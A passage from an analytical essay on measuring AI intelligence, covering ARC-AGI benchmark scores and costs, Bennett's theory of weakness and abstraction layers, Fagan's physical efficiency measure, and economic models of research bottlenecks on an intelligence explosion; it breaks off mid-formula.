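The 100 per cent score on version 3 depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry only its written notes from one move to the next. Its other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the standard setup GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 81.2 per cent.

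An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in ARC Prize's official setup and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own setup, which retained the model's reasoning and summarised older context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they are general-purpose, open to all customers and not made for the test. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so OpenAI's setup seems the fairer comparison with humans.

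### Did more computing produce the gains?

Higher scores on these tests would be weak evidence of better learning if AI systems had achieved them only by using more computing power on each puzzle. The early results partly fit that explanation. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent on version 1 in 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the computing power, according to a statement by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog.

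The extra computing cut o3's error rate from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. If capability is the inverse of the error rate, its elasticity with respect to computing is about 0.13, meaning that capability grew far less than proportionally.

The increase in computing per puzzle probably explains more of the jump from GPT-4o to o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the cheaper o3 run used 33.5 million tokens to make six attempts at each of 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt. GPT-4o was not built to reason at length before answering. But OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public puzzles, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer thinking from that of better training.

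Since then, scores have risen while costs have fallen. The cheaper o3 run cost $2,680, or about $27 per puzzle. In July 2026, 19 months later, DeepSeek V4 Flash achieved a better score, 89.0 per cent, for 2 cents per puzzle, about 1,300 times less. On version 2, the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent at 20 cents per puzzle, and DeepSeek's model scored 61.4 per cent at 4 cents.

Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips and price competition, which are unrelated to learning. But a thousandfold drop in 19 months is hard to explain unless the models also became much more efficient.

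DeepSeek's model also shows how much a single system gains from longer thinking. Raising the thinking setting from lowest to highest increased its score from 84 to 89 per cent on version 1 and from 46 to 61.4 per cent on version 2, so it reached most of its top score on both versions at the lowest setting.

Higher spending explains even less of the rise on version 3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent in May 2026 for about $10,000. Four months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 in the standard setup, and 99.9 per cent for $19,000 with the adapter. In the standard setup, the setting with the most reasoning was also the cheapest. The low setting scored only 17.5 per cent and cost $38,000, probably because a model that plans badly makes many more moves.

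These figures cover the cost of running a model on the test, not the cost of training it. Developers may have moved computation from the test to training, where ARC Prize doesn't count it.

### Priors and training that nobody can measure

GPT-6 Astra also did well on the part of the formula that version 3 does measure. At its highest setting with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that it no longer does. If experience meant only the moves a player makes in a new game, this model would learn more efficiently than most people.

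Critics reply that Claude Opus 5 learned much of what it needed beforehand. Anthropic developed it after the format of version 3 became public, and in July 2026 the model nearly quadrupled the record, to 30.2 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles could explain part of the gain. On Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

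Ning's results fit the suspicion, but they can't show what data Anthropic used. They also predate the models that now score near 100 per cent on unpublished games. Training on similar puzzles may have helped those models too, but what they learned clearly transfers to new games.

In one experiment, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, used software that people had written by hand for one known game. It scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one. The skill didn't transfer, which is almost exactly what Chollet means by buying skill with priors.

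Small models that train only on ARC puzzles give a cleaner test of learning from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the engineer Mithil Vakde argues that, excluding large language models and methods that rely on synthetic data, the benchmark is still far from solved as a test of data efficiency. Vakde's model learned from about 1,000 puzzles and scored 44 per cent on version 1's public test puzzles, but only 7 per cent on version 2.

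Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger model of this kind, with 75 million parameters. The model trained and took the test in a little over four hours on one processor, and solved about 76 per cent of version 1's public puzzles and 17 per cent of version 2's. These models are much closer to the conditions Chollet had in mind, but they remain well behind people and the large models on version 2.

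But even their priors are hard to count. Cognizant's engineers built some of their understanding of the task into the model by designing it around two-dimensional grids and generating altered copies of the training puzzles. Nicky Case and Nora Danger did the same with a program that has no neural network, which they built from hand-written pattern finders. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that it solves 13 per cent of version 2's public puzzles at $0.000035 each. That is over 1,000 times cheaper per puzzle than DeepSeek's model, but the cost doesn't measure how much of the work the programmers had already done.

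A large language model's score under the formula depends on when measurement starts. Suppose a trained model already has 0.8 of the information needed to win a new game and gets the other 0.2 by playing. If measurement starts with the game, knowledge from training counts as priors, and with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 the model scores 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.6. If measurement starts before training, that knowledge counts as experience. If training supplied relevant information equal to 5.8 times the solution, the model would score 0.6 / (5.8 + 0.2), or 0.1.

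A defender of the models can say that people also start with priors, since Chollet counts what evolution built into the human brain as priors. The volume of training data doesn't settle the matter either, because the formula counts only information relevant to the task, and most text is irrelevant to winning an unfamiliar game. A critic can answer that our ancestors never saw thousands of puzzles resembling the test. Neither side can calculate how much relevant information people or models bring to the test.

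The results therefore support Chollet's warning that high skill can come from what developers put into a system. They also count against taking the low early scores as a sign that such models could not adapt to new tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work outside a test. Faisal says version 4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas.

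## Bennett's theory: intelligence limited by what a body can represent

Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's both depend on program length, and therefore on the reference machine that runs the programs. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that this dependence reflects a wider mistake, which is to treat software as intelligent apart from the hardware that runs it. He builds a mathematical theory in which the distinctions a body can represent limit how intelligently it can behave.

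### Computational dualism

Bennett uses three functions to describe an AI system: f₁ is the program, f₂ is the hardware that interprets it, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who decide whether the system has done its job.

success = f₃(f₂(f₁))

A change in f₂ can turn success into failure while f₁ stays the same. For example, a program might steer a robot around obstacles by sending 0 for left and 1 for right. If an engineer swaps two wires, the same program steers the robot into the obstacles. Bennett concludes that a claim about the intelligence of the program alone is subjective. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's performance depends on its reference machine.

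He calls the idea of a free-standing software mind "computational dualism", after the philosopher René Descartes. Descartes held that mind and body are different substances, which interact through the pineal gland in the brain. AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine, according to Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*

The charge is stronger against theories of pure software, such as AIXI, than against forecasts about real machines. Computer makers follow shared standards, so a chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead will choose the same moves on any ordinary laptop. Someone can therefore call the program strong without saying which laptop runs it. Forecasters also usually have a whole system in mind, including its chips and internet connection.

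Bennett's alternative draws on enactivism, the view that a creature thinks with its body and surroundings. On this view, someone who works out a sum on paper is partly thinking with the paper. The theory therefore describes the body and everything around it as facts about a single environment, with no separate agent.

### From states to statements

Imagine a room with a door, and a device that can sense the time of day and work the lock. The room has four states:

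1. day, door locked
2. day, door unlocked
3. night, door locked
4. night, door unlocked

The device can represent three facts: a ("it is day"), b ("the door is locked") and c ("it is night"). Bennett's terms apply to it as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative program | A set of states; the program is true in those states and false in the rest | a = {1, 2}, b = {1, 3}, c = {3, 4} |
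| Abstraction layer | The finite set of distinctions that a physical system can embody | What the device can sense and do |
| Vocabulary | The programs that make up an abstraction layer | a, b and c |
| Statement | A set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true at once | {a, b}, true in state 1 |
| Completion | A statement that keeps everything in another statement and may add to it | {a, b} is a completion of {a} |
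| Extension | All the completions of a statement, including itself | {a} and {a, b}, for the statement {a} |
| Weakness | The number of statements in the extension | 2, for the statement {a} |

The device has six statements. It can't combine a with c, because no state is both day and night.

| Statement | Completions | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (says nothing) | All six statements | 6 |
| {a} | {a}, {a, b} | 2 |
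| {b} | {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} | 3 |
| {c} | {c}, {b, c} | 2 |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | 1 |
| {b, c} | {b, c} | 1 |

A weaker statement commits the device to less and leaves more open.

### Tasks, policies and utility

A task consists of some inputs and the correct outputs for them, where every output is a completion of an input. A policy is a statement that restricts which completions the device may choose. It is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs:

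completions of the inputs that are also completions of the policy = correct outputs

Suppose the input is {a} and the correct output is {a, b}, meaning that the door should be locked by day. The input has two completions, {a} and {a, b}, and a correct policy must allow only the second. Two policies do this, {b} ("the door is locked"), which has a weakness of 3, and {a, b} ("it is day and the door is locked"), which has a weakness of 1. The empty statement and {a} also allow the wrong output, {a}, while {c} and {b, c} allow neither completion.

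If the task also includes the input {c} with the correct output {b, c}, meaning the door should be locked at night too, only {b} still works. A learner that chose {b}, the weaker policy, has learned the whole task from the daytime example, whereas one that chose {a, b} has to start again. Bennett calls the daytime task a child of the larger one. He equates intelligence with learning the larger task from fewer examples, and his rule for doing so is to make explanations no more specific than necessary.

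The utility of a task measures how much room a vocabulary leaves for weak policies:

utility = weakness of the weakest correct policy − number of correct outputs

For the daytime task, utility is 3 − 1 = 2. If the device loses c from its vocabulary, {b} has only two completions, {b} and {a, b}, and utility falls to 1. The device also can't represent the night-time input, so no amount of computing power would let it learn the larger task.

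Weakness is a scalar measure of the policies in one vocabulary. To compare whole systems, Bennett proposes a criterion closer to dominance. System A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and some that B can't.

### The upper bound

Bennett's main proposition is that when a goal can be pursued with different vocabularies, the most intelligent choice is the vocabulary with the highest utility, combined with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. The proof uses his earlier result that the weakest correct policy is the most likely to generalise, meaning that it will also be correct for a larger task. Utility measures how weak a correct policy can be, so the vocabulary with the highest utility allows the weakest correct policy available in any vocabulary.

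Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every possible program. For the room, that would mean 16 programs and 942 statements, instead of 3 and 6. Adding a fifth state would raise those totals to 32 and 325,262. Bennett says this upper bound is unattainable in practice because people can build only systems with finite vocabularies. He also warns that too large a vocabulary could make tasks intractable.

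He also notes that utility can rise without changing which policies are weakest. Suppose the device gains a fourth program, d = {1, 2, 3}, which is true exactly when a or b is true. The number of statements doubles to 12. The daytime task now has two correct outputs, {a, b} and {a, b, d}, and the weakness of {b} rises to 6, so utility goes from 2 to 4. Yet {b} is still the best policy, and the device can't tell apart any states that it couldn't before, so doubling utility doesn't mean doubling ability.

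### When weaker policies generalise better

The first step of the proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because, Bennett argues, any other assumption would make the environment favour some goals over others. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) proves the earlier result by counting the statements that could become correct outputs in the future, and then how many sets of them fit inside a policy's extension. After the daytime task, the room has four such statements and so 16 possible sets. Four of these fit inside the extension of {b}, but only one, the empty set, fits inside that of {a, b}. By this count, {b} has a 25 per cent chance of generalising and {a, b} about 6 per cent.

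But this count doesn't match Bennett's definition of a correct policy, which must allow the correct outputs and no others. For any set of inputs, each policy is correct for exactly one set of outputs. When night is added as an input, {b} is correct if the door should be locked then too, and {a, b} is correct if the device has no correct output at night. If every combination of inputs and outputs is equally likely, neither policy has an advantage, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

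Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, reports that his 2025 doctoral thesis repaired and restated the result. The 2026 paper renames weakness "freedom", because people hated the old name, and proves a version with an explicitly looser test. Each new situation has one or more required outputs, chosen at random. A policy passes if it allows all of them, and it can allow others without penalty. With three possible outputs, there are seven possible sets of required outputs.

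| Outputs the policy allows | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 | 3 in 7 |
| 3 | 7 in 7 |

Among policies that fit the examples so far, the chance of passing the test is exactly proportional to weakness. But a policy that allows everything in new situations always passes. This makes the test reasonable for a system that must keep its options open, but poor for one that prescribes drugs, where much of the skill is ruling out wrong answers. Bennett acknowledges that testing for exact correctness would require specifying which outputs are forbidden.

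So the most permissive policy is the best bet only if the future mostly adds requirements and rarely adds prohibitions. That may be true of many real tasks, but it is an assumption about the world, like Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments.

### Experiments on weakness and simplicity

Weak policies are often simple too. In the room, {b} is both the weakest correct policy and the shortest. But a simple claim isn't always weak. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", which is short but rules out almost everything.

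In 2023 Bennett compared choosing the weakest hypothesis with choosing the shortest when learning binary arithmetic. Each problem consisted of 16 eight-bit strings. The first four bits were the input to an addition or multiplication, and the last four were the answer. A program received some of the strings and produced the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them. Each hypothesis then had to reconstruct all 16 strings after one of the eight bit positions was deleted. It counted as generalising only if it got every string right and added no wrong ones.

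| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis generalised | Shortest hypothesis generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often. Bennett's later papers call this a gain of 110 to 500 per cent, but it is a gain of 10 to 400 per cent. For addition with six examples, where the ratio was lowest, the difference between the methods was well within the margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The advantage is clear with 10 or 14 examples, and it is more persuasive than the proof because the experiment required exact correctness. But the problems were tiny, and both methods came from the same purpose-built program, so the results don't show how weakness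 would compare with the methods behind today's AI.

These results also show no sign of sublinear scaling. When the number of addition examples rose from 6 to 14, a little over double, the weakest hypothesis generalised about six times as often. Growth at that pace can't continue, because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

Bennett's 2026 paper applies the idea to small neural networks trained by explorative modelling, in which a model makes several attempts at each example and learns only from the closest one. A model with only one attempt tends to settle on a common answer, while several attempts let it keep a wider range of answers. In 144 training runs with 12 possible outputs, more attempts generally led to a wider range of outputs. When all outputs were equally common in training, models that made 16 attempts could produce all 12.

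He then tested whether range was useful for choosing between trained models. In each of 30 simulated worlds, a few of the 12 possible outputs dominated the training examples, but each was correct equally often in the test. The first rule chose the model that did best on data like the training examples. The second chose a model that did nearly as well on that data but kept more outputs available. The first rule's models included the right output among eight attempts 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with 38.9 per cent for the second rule's models, which did better in 29 of the 30 worlds.

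Bennett designed this test to reward range, and the second rule could also use the test's inputs, though not the answers. The models it chose had also made about 43 per cent more attempts in training. When he compared only models with equal training, the gain shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 0.6, but stayed positive in all 30 worlds.

Measuring freedom in a large language model would be harder. These models give every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so every model appears to allow every output. Researchers would have to decide how likely an output must be to count as allowed, and Bennett warns that changing this threshold changes the score.

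### Limits from lower layers

A computer has several abstraction layers. A program runs on an instruction set, which runs on circuits. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, shows how a policy at one layer limits the layer above. Each completion that the lower policy leaves open becomes a program in the upper layer's vocabulary, which leads to what he calls the Law of the Stack:

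upper utility + number of correct upper outputs ≤ 2^(weakness of the lower policy)

In the room, {b} has three completions, which are true in states {1, 3}, {1} and {3}. A layer built on {b} therefore has three programs, which form six statements, within the limit of 2³ = 8. A layer built on {a, b} has only one program, so the device's choice of {a, b} at the lower level reduces the number of statements available to the upper level from six to two.

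Bennett uses the law to argue that living things are more intelligent than today's AI, meaning that they adapt with fewer examples and less energy. Cells, organs and whole animals adapt, while the chips that run an AI model stay as they were made. He cites lab-grown human brain cells that learned the video game Pong from much less experience than a conventional learning program needed. He limits the claim to today's AI, and points out that engineers already make chips whose circuits they can rewire after manufacture.

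The law is a weak basis for predicting slow progress. Each extra completion at the lower layer doubles the limit on the layer above, so 100 completions give a limit of about 10^30. The limit matters only when the lower layer has very few completions, and Bennett does not show that modern chips are close to that point.

### The cost of a larger vocabulary

Bennett's definitions suggest another obstacle, though he does not prove the result inferred from them here. A vocabulary of n programs has up to 2^n statements, because a statement can include or omit each program. Even at a billion statements per second, a learner that checked every one as a possible policy would soon take too long as n grew.

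| Programs in the vocabulary | Statements, if all programs are compatible | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | About 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |

Doubling the computing power would let a learner search a vocabulary with just one more program. Capability grows only logarithmically with computing power if it means the size of the vocabulary that a learner can search, but in direct proportion if it means the number of statements searched.

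The exponential growth is also a worst case. If no two programs can be true together, n programs form only n + 1 statements. Learners can often avoid a full search too. In the room, for example, the weakest correct policy is what the correct output adds to the input. Bennett warns that large vocabularies could make tasks intractable, and says that higher utility may make the search for correct policies take more resources.

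### "Safer, but more limited"

Bennett concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. He reasons that physical bodies fall far short of the bound, and that research on the dangers of AGI has assumed a disembodied mind.

His theory does support one kind of limit. With a fixed, finite vocabulary there are finitely many policies, and once a system has found the best one for its tasks, more computing power can't improve its choice, just as it can't improve a perfect player of tic-tac-toe. But the theory can't be used to predict how soon a system would reach this limit. It could take very long, since even one gigabyte of memory (8 billion bits) can be in 2^8,000,000,000 states. People have finite vocabularies too, so the bound doesn't show that machines will stop near the human level.

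An AI system's vocabulary isn't fixed. Developers can add sensors, instruments and processors, and a machine that designs hardware could do the same for its successors. Bennett advises AI builders to raise utility while keeping the vocabulary small, and a self-improving machine could follow the same advice. The bound doesn't relate utility to money, energy or computing power, so it doesn't show how fast capability grows with any of them.

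In his 2025 survey, Bennett made the more testable claim that systems built mainly by scaling up, such as GPT-4, struggle with novelty and always will, because novel things by definition have few examples. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has won unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people. Bennett could answer that newer models aren't pure products of scale, since he already classed OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid. That answer would preserve his claim about GPT-4, but the limit would then not apply to the systems developers now build.

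The claim that a limited system is safer has even less support. The proposition doesn't cover whether a system's goals are compatible with human interests, and a device that can't represent some kind of harm can't avoid it on purpose. Bennett's later work also describes a danger from too little freedom. If the constraints on a system of many parts become too tight, no single policy may suit all of them, and some parts may go on acting for their own ends. He compares this to cancer, in which cells stop serving the body and grow independently.

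### Intelligence as work per unit of information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, also treats intelligence as a property of physical systems, but measures it as an efficiency:

intelligence = goal-directed work ÷ information processed irreversibly

A system processes information irreversibly when it merges previously distinct states, as a computer does when it overwrites its memory. Fagan measures this information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Work means the physical change the system causes in its surroundings, compared with what would have happened if it had stayed passive. Someone who sets off an avalanche, rather than just watching it, gets credit for it to the extent that it serves the goal.

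This gives a ratio scale, so "twice as intelligent" has a definite meaning, which it doesn't have for Bennett's utility. But as with Chollet's measure, greater efficiency doesn't necessarily mean greater achievement. Suppose system A does 100 joules of useful work while processing 10^12 nats, and system B does 1,000 joules while processing 10^14. By this measure, A is ten times as intelligent, even though it does less work.

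Under Landauer's principle, erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Fagan's theory extends the principle from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. At room temperature, the minimum under the original principle is about 4 × 10^(−21) joules per nat, so a one-gigawatt data centre could irreversibly process at most about 2.4 × 10^29 nats per second.

This limit is real, but it scales linearly with power. Twice the power allows twice the information processing, so if useful work per nat stays the same, the maximum useful work doubles too. Scaling would be sublinear only if larger systems got less work out of each nat, which researchers would have to measure. Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum, so engineers can improve them a lot before reaching it. The minimum also doesn't apply to reversible steps, and Fagan examines how systems can use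 these to do the same work with less irreversible processing.

Work is also an odd measure of intellectual achievement, because proving a famous theorem does almost no physical work, while flipping a switch to open a dam's gates can release an enormous amount of energy with a single bit of information. Fagan deliberately counts small actions with large physical effects, so the measure is closer to power over the world than to skill at solving problems.

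The score also depends on where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Fagan proposes choosing the smallest boundary that gives the highest efficiency. For an AI company's research system, this rule could determine whether the human engineers count as part of the intelligence or part of its environment.

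## Models in which experiments and other inputs cap the return to intelligence

An AI company's research depends on chips, data, experiments and people as well as intelligence. Two inputs are complementary if neither can fully replace the other, so that the scarcer one limits the result. Chollet argued informally that such bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion. Formal models show how severe these bottlenecks would have to be to prevent one.

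### The harmonic mean

Suppose capability depends equally on thinking and experiments and equals their harmonic mean:

capability = 2 / (1/thinking + 1/experiments)

The table compares this with two other ways of averaging the same inputs.

| Thinking | Experiments | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
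| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With experiments fixed at 1, no amount of thinking raises the harmonic mean above 2. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) uses the same example in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* to show how a bottleneck works. The elasticity of capability with respect to thinking is 0.5 when thinking is 1, 0.09 when it is 10, and 0.01 when it is 100.

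In the last row, both inputs and capability rise to 10, so the scaling is linear. Having several dimensions is therefore not enough to make capability grow sublinearly. The sublinear growth in the harmonic column occurs because the inputs are complementary and one of them does not grow.

The harmonic mean fits any job whose steps follow one another, because their times add up. If thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time and thinking becomes 10 times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its original time, so it runs 1.82 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sum to two processes in AI development whose computing requirements add up. If AI helps researchers improve only one of the two, progress speeds up briefly and then stalls.

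Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a buyer seeking the most output for their money changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. σ is 0.5 when output is the harmonic mean of the inputs and 1 when it is the geometric mean. Increasing one input alone raises output only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1, but without limit if σ is above 1.

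### Infinite intelligence on some of the tasks

Jones applies this to a research team with a fixed budget. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the results combine as a harmonic mean. A third of the budget goes to machines and other non-labour costs, roughly the share in official statistics on research spending.

If every machine became infinitely good at its present tasks, those tasks would cost nothing, and the team could spend 1.5 times as much on the human ones. The machine tasks had also caused a third of the delay, and removing that third would give another factor of 1.5. Progress would then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

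| Tasks done by infinitely capable AI | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the present machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| All of the present machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| All of those and 25% of the human tasks | 4 times |
| All of those and 90% of the human tasks | 225 times |

The first row allows for microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which a more intelligent program does not replace. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however well it did them. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics. These figures are for the initial jump, and the long-run gain is smaller if discoveries become harder to find.

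### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, splits a system's real-world competence into three inputs:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

- I is intelligence, which here means skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be true, given the same knowledge and computing budget.
- K is knowledge that the system can use for the task.
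- C is control, the set of actions that the system is able and allowed to take.

Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term stands for discovery, the second for following known recipes, and the third for the effect of access alone, which is large for a foolish ruler with an army.

Suppose I and K are both 0.5 and C is 0.2. Competence is then 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.35. Doubling intelligence raises it to 0.40, a gain of 14 per cent, while doubling control raises it to 0.70. In this formula, the elasticity of competence with respect to intelligence can never exceed one third, because the other two terms are each at least as large as the first.

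This sublinear scaling follows from the formula Luuk chose, and Luuk calls the sum an accounting device, not a calibrated law. But doubling all three inputs multiplies the first term by eight, so a model with several dimensions can also produce superlinear growth.

### How much faster a better guesser works

A second model covers the discovery term in more detail. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive, and tests them one at a time. Luuk represents intelligence by a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

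β + (1 − β) × r

The average number of tests before a success is 1 divided by this chance. Dividing the weaker agent's average by the stronger agent's gives the speedup:

speedup = (β_high + (1 − β_high) × r) / (β_low + (1 − β_low) × r)

For a strong agent at 0.9 and an ordinary one at 0.1:

| Productive hypotheses | Tests needed at 0.9 | Tests needed at 0.1 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
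| 50% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1.11 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 1.11 | 10 | Just under 9 |

Intelligence hardly helps when good hypotheses are common, because anyone can find one. As good hypotheses become rarer, random picks almost never succeed, and the speedup approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, which it cannot exceed however hard the problem is.

### The simulation

Luuk tested this bound in a simulated world with 100 yes-or-no hypotheses. Confirming a productive hypothesis raises the agent's score by an amount that can depend on what the agent has already confirmed. Some hypotheses become testable only after others, just as much of physics requires calculus first. Most scenarios also include hypotheses that can never raise the score.

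In the first two scenarios the agent already knows 70 of the 100, and in the other four it knows 10 and faces 900 useless hypotheses. A test takes 1 time unit in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. Two scenarios add approvals, which make ten key hypotheses much slower to test. Luuk ran each of the six scenarios 100 times at five levels of intelligence and recorded how long the agents took to make every available gain.

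| Scenario | Time at 0.1 | Time at 0.9 | Time at 1.0 | Speedup from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much known, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Much known, 300 useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Little known, fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Little known, fast tests, approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Little known, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
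| Little known, slow tests, approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect agent needed 902 time units with slow tests and 9.4 with fast ones. It ran about nine tests in either case, so almost all of the gap comes from the hundredfold difference in test time that Luuk built in.

Slow tests did not reduce the strong agent's advantage over the ordinary one, which was 8.9-fold with slow tests and 8.6-fold with fast ones, because running a ninth as many tests cuts the total time to a ninth at any test speed. The approvals worked more like the harmonic mean, because they added a delay that good guessing could not remove. With fast tests, the approvals made the strong agent take nearly five times as long, but the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long.

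Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, because intelligence gives a large advantage only on hard problems, and hard problems in the physical world also tend to need slow tests. The first two rows show part of this. Adding 300 useless hypotheses raised the speedup from 1.8 to 7.5, but mainly by slowing the ordinary agent, and the strong agent got no faster.

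The model produces a ceiling on speed more than it produces sublinear scaling. When one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, an agent with a β of 0.1 works about 0.9 per cent faster for each one per cent rise in β. For an agent with a β of 0.9, the gain is even closer to one per cent. Speed therefore rises almost in proportion to β until β reaches its maximum of 1. The model does not relate β to computing power.

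### Better tests as well as better guesses

The ceiling of 9 depends on giving the ordinary agent a β of 0.1, a value nobody has measured. Luuk also tried agents at 0.009 and 0.0009, for which the ceilings are 100 and 1,000. With little knowledge, fast tests and no approvals, the measured speedups were 54.5 and 77.2. They were below those ceilings partly because the pool held only about 1,000 hypotheses, so an agent picking almost at random could get through most of them. Luuk cites an estimate of 10^33 drug-like molecules, too many for any agent to work through at random.

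The claim that difficulty doesn't affect the ceiling also requires β to stay the same as problems get harder. Someone who spots the one good idea among ten in a tenth of attempts will surely succeed less often when there is one among a billion. If the ordinary agent's β falls faster than the strong agent's, the ceiling rises with difficulty.

Intelligence in this model changes only which hypothesis the agent tries next, and each test gives a yes or no about that one hypothesis. But a good scientist also designs better tests. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidates is right. Checking them one by one takes about 500 tests on average, but if each test rules out half of the remaining candidates, about 10 are enough. Luuk replies that the perfect agent already needs close to the minimum number of tests, so better tests could add little. But that agent needs so few because it knows in advance which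 hypotheses will pass, which Luuk admits is unrealistically generous. A real agent doesn't know this, so it would gain much more from better tests.

Luuk says the strongest assumption is that test times stay fixed. A new instrument needs testing too, but it can make every later test faster. If the first of nine physical tests produced an instrument that cut the other eight from 100 time units to 10 each, the total would fall from 900 to 180.

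Running tests in parallel speeds up everyone but reduces the advantage of intelligence. With one productive hypothesis in a hundred, an ordinary agent that makes 20 independent picks and tests them all at once has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, the same chance the strong agent has from a single test. Plentiful laboratories can therefore substitute for intelligence. Luuk points out that extra laboratories don't help when each test depends on the result of the last.

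A superintelligence might still need experiments to confirm its predictions. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, and Luuk argues that the prediction became knowledge only then. Confirmation can take decades, but people often act successfully on predictions that they haven't confirmed in every detail. Luuk accepts that mathematics needs no experiments and that tests inside computers can be very fast, so the physical bottleneck is weakest in those areas. Luuk advises putting limits on what AI systems can know and do ahead of limits on their intelligence.

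AI research lies between these cases. Its experiments run on computers, but training a model to test an idea can take a lot of computing power.

### Research tasks that only people can do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a different bottleneck in AI research. AI can do some research tasks, and people must do the rest. The tasks are complementary, so a team whose AI writes code instantly still has to wait for a person to decide which experiment to run.

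Let the company have unlimited computing power on which to run its AI researchers. Its research capacity still cannot exceed

human labour / (1 − automated share)^(1/(1 − σ))

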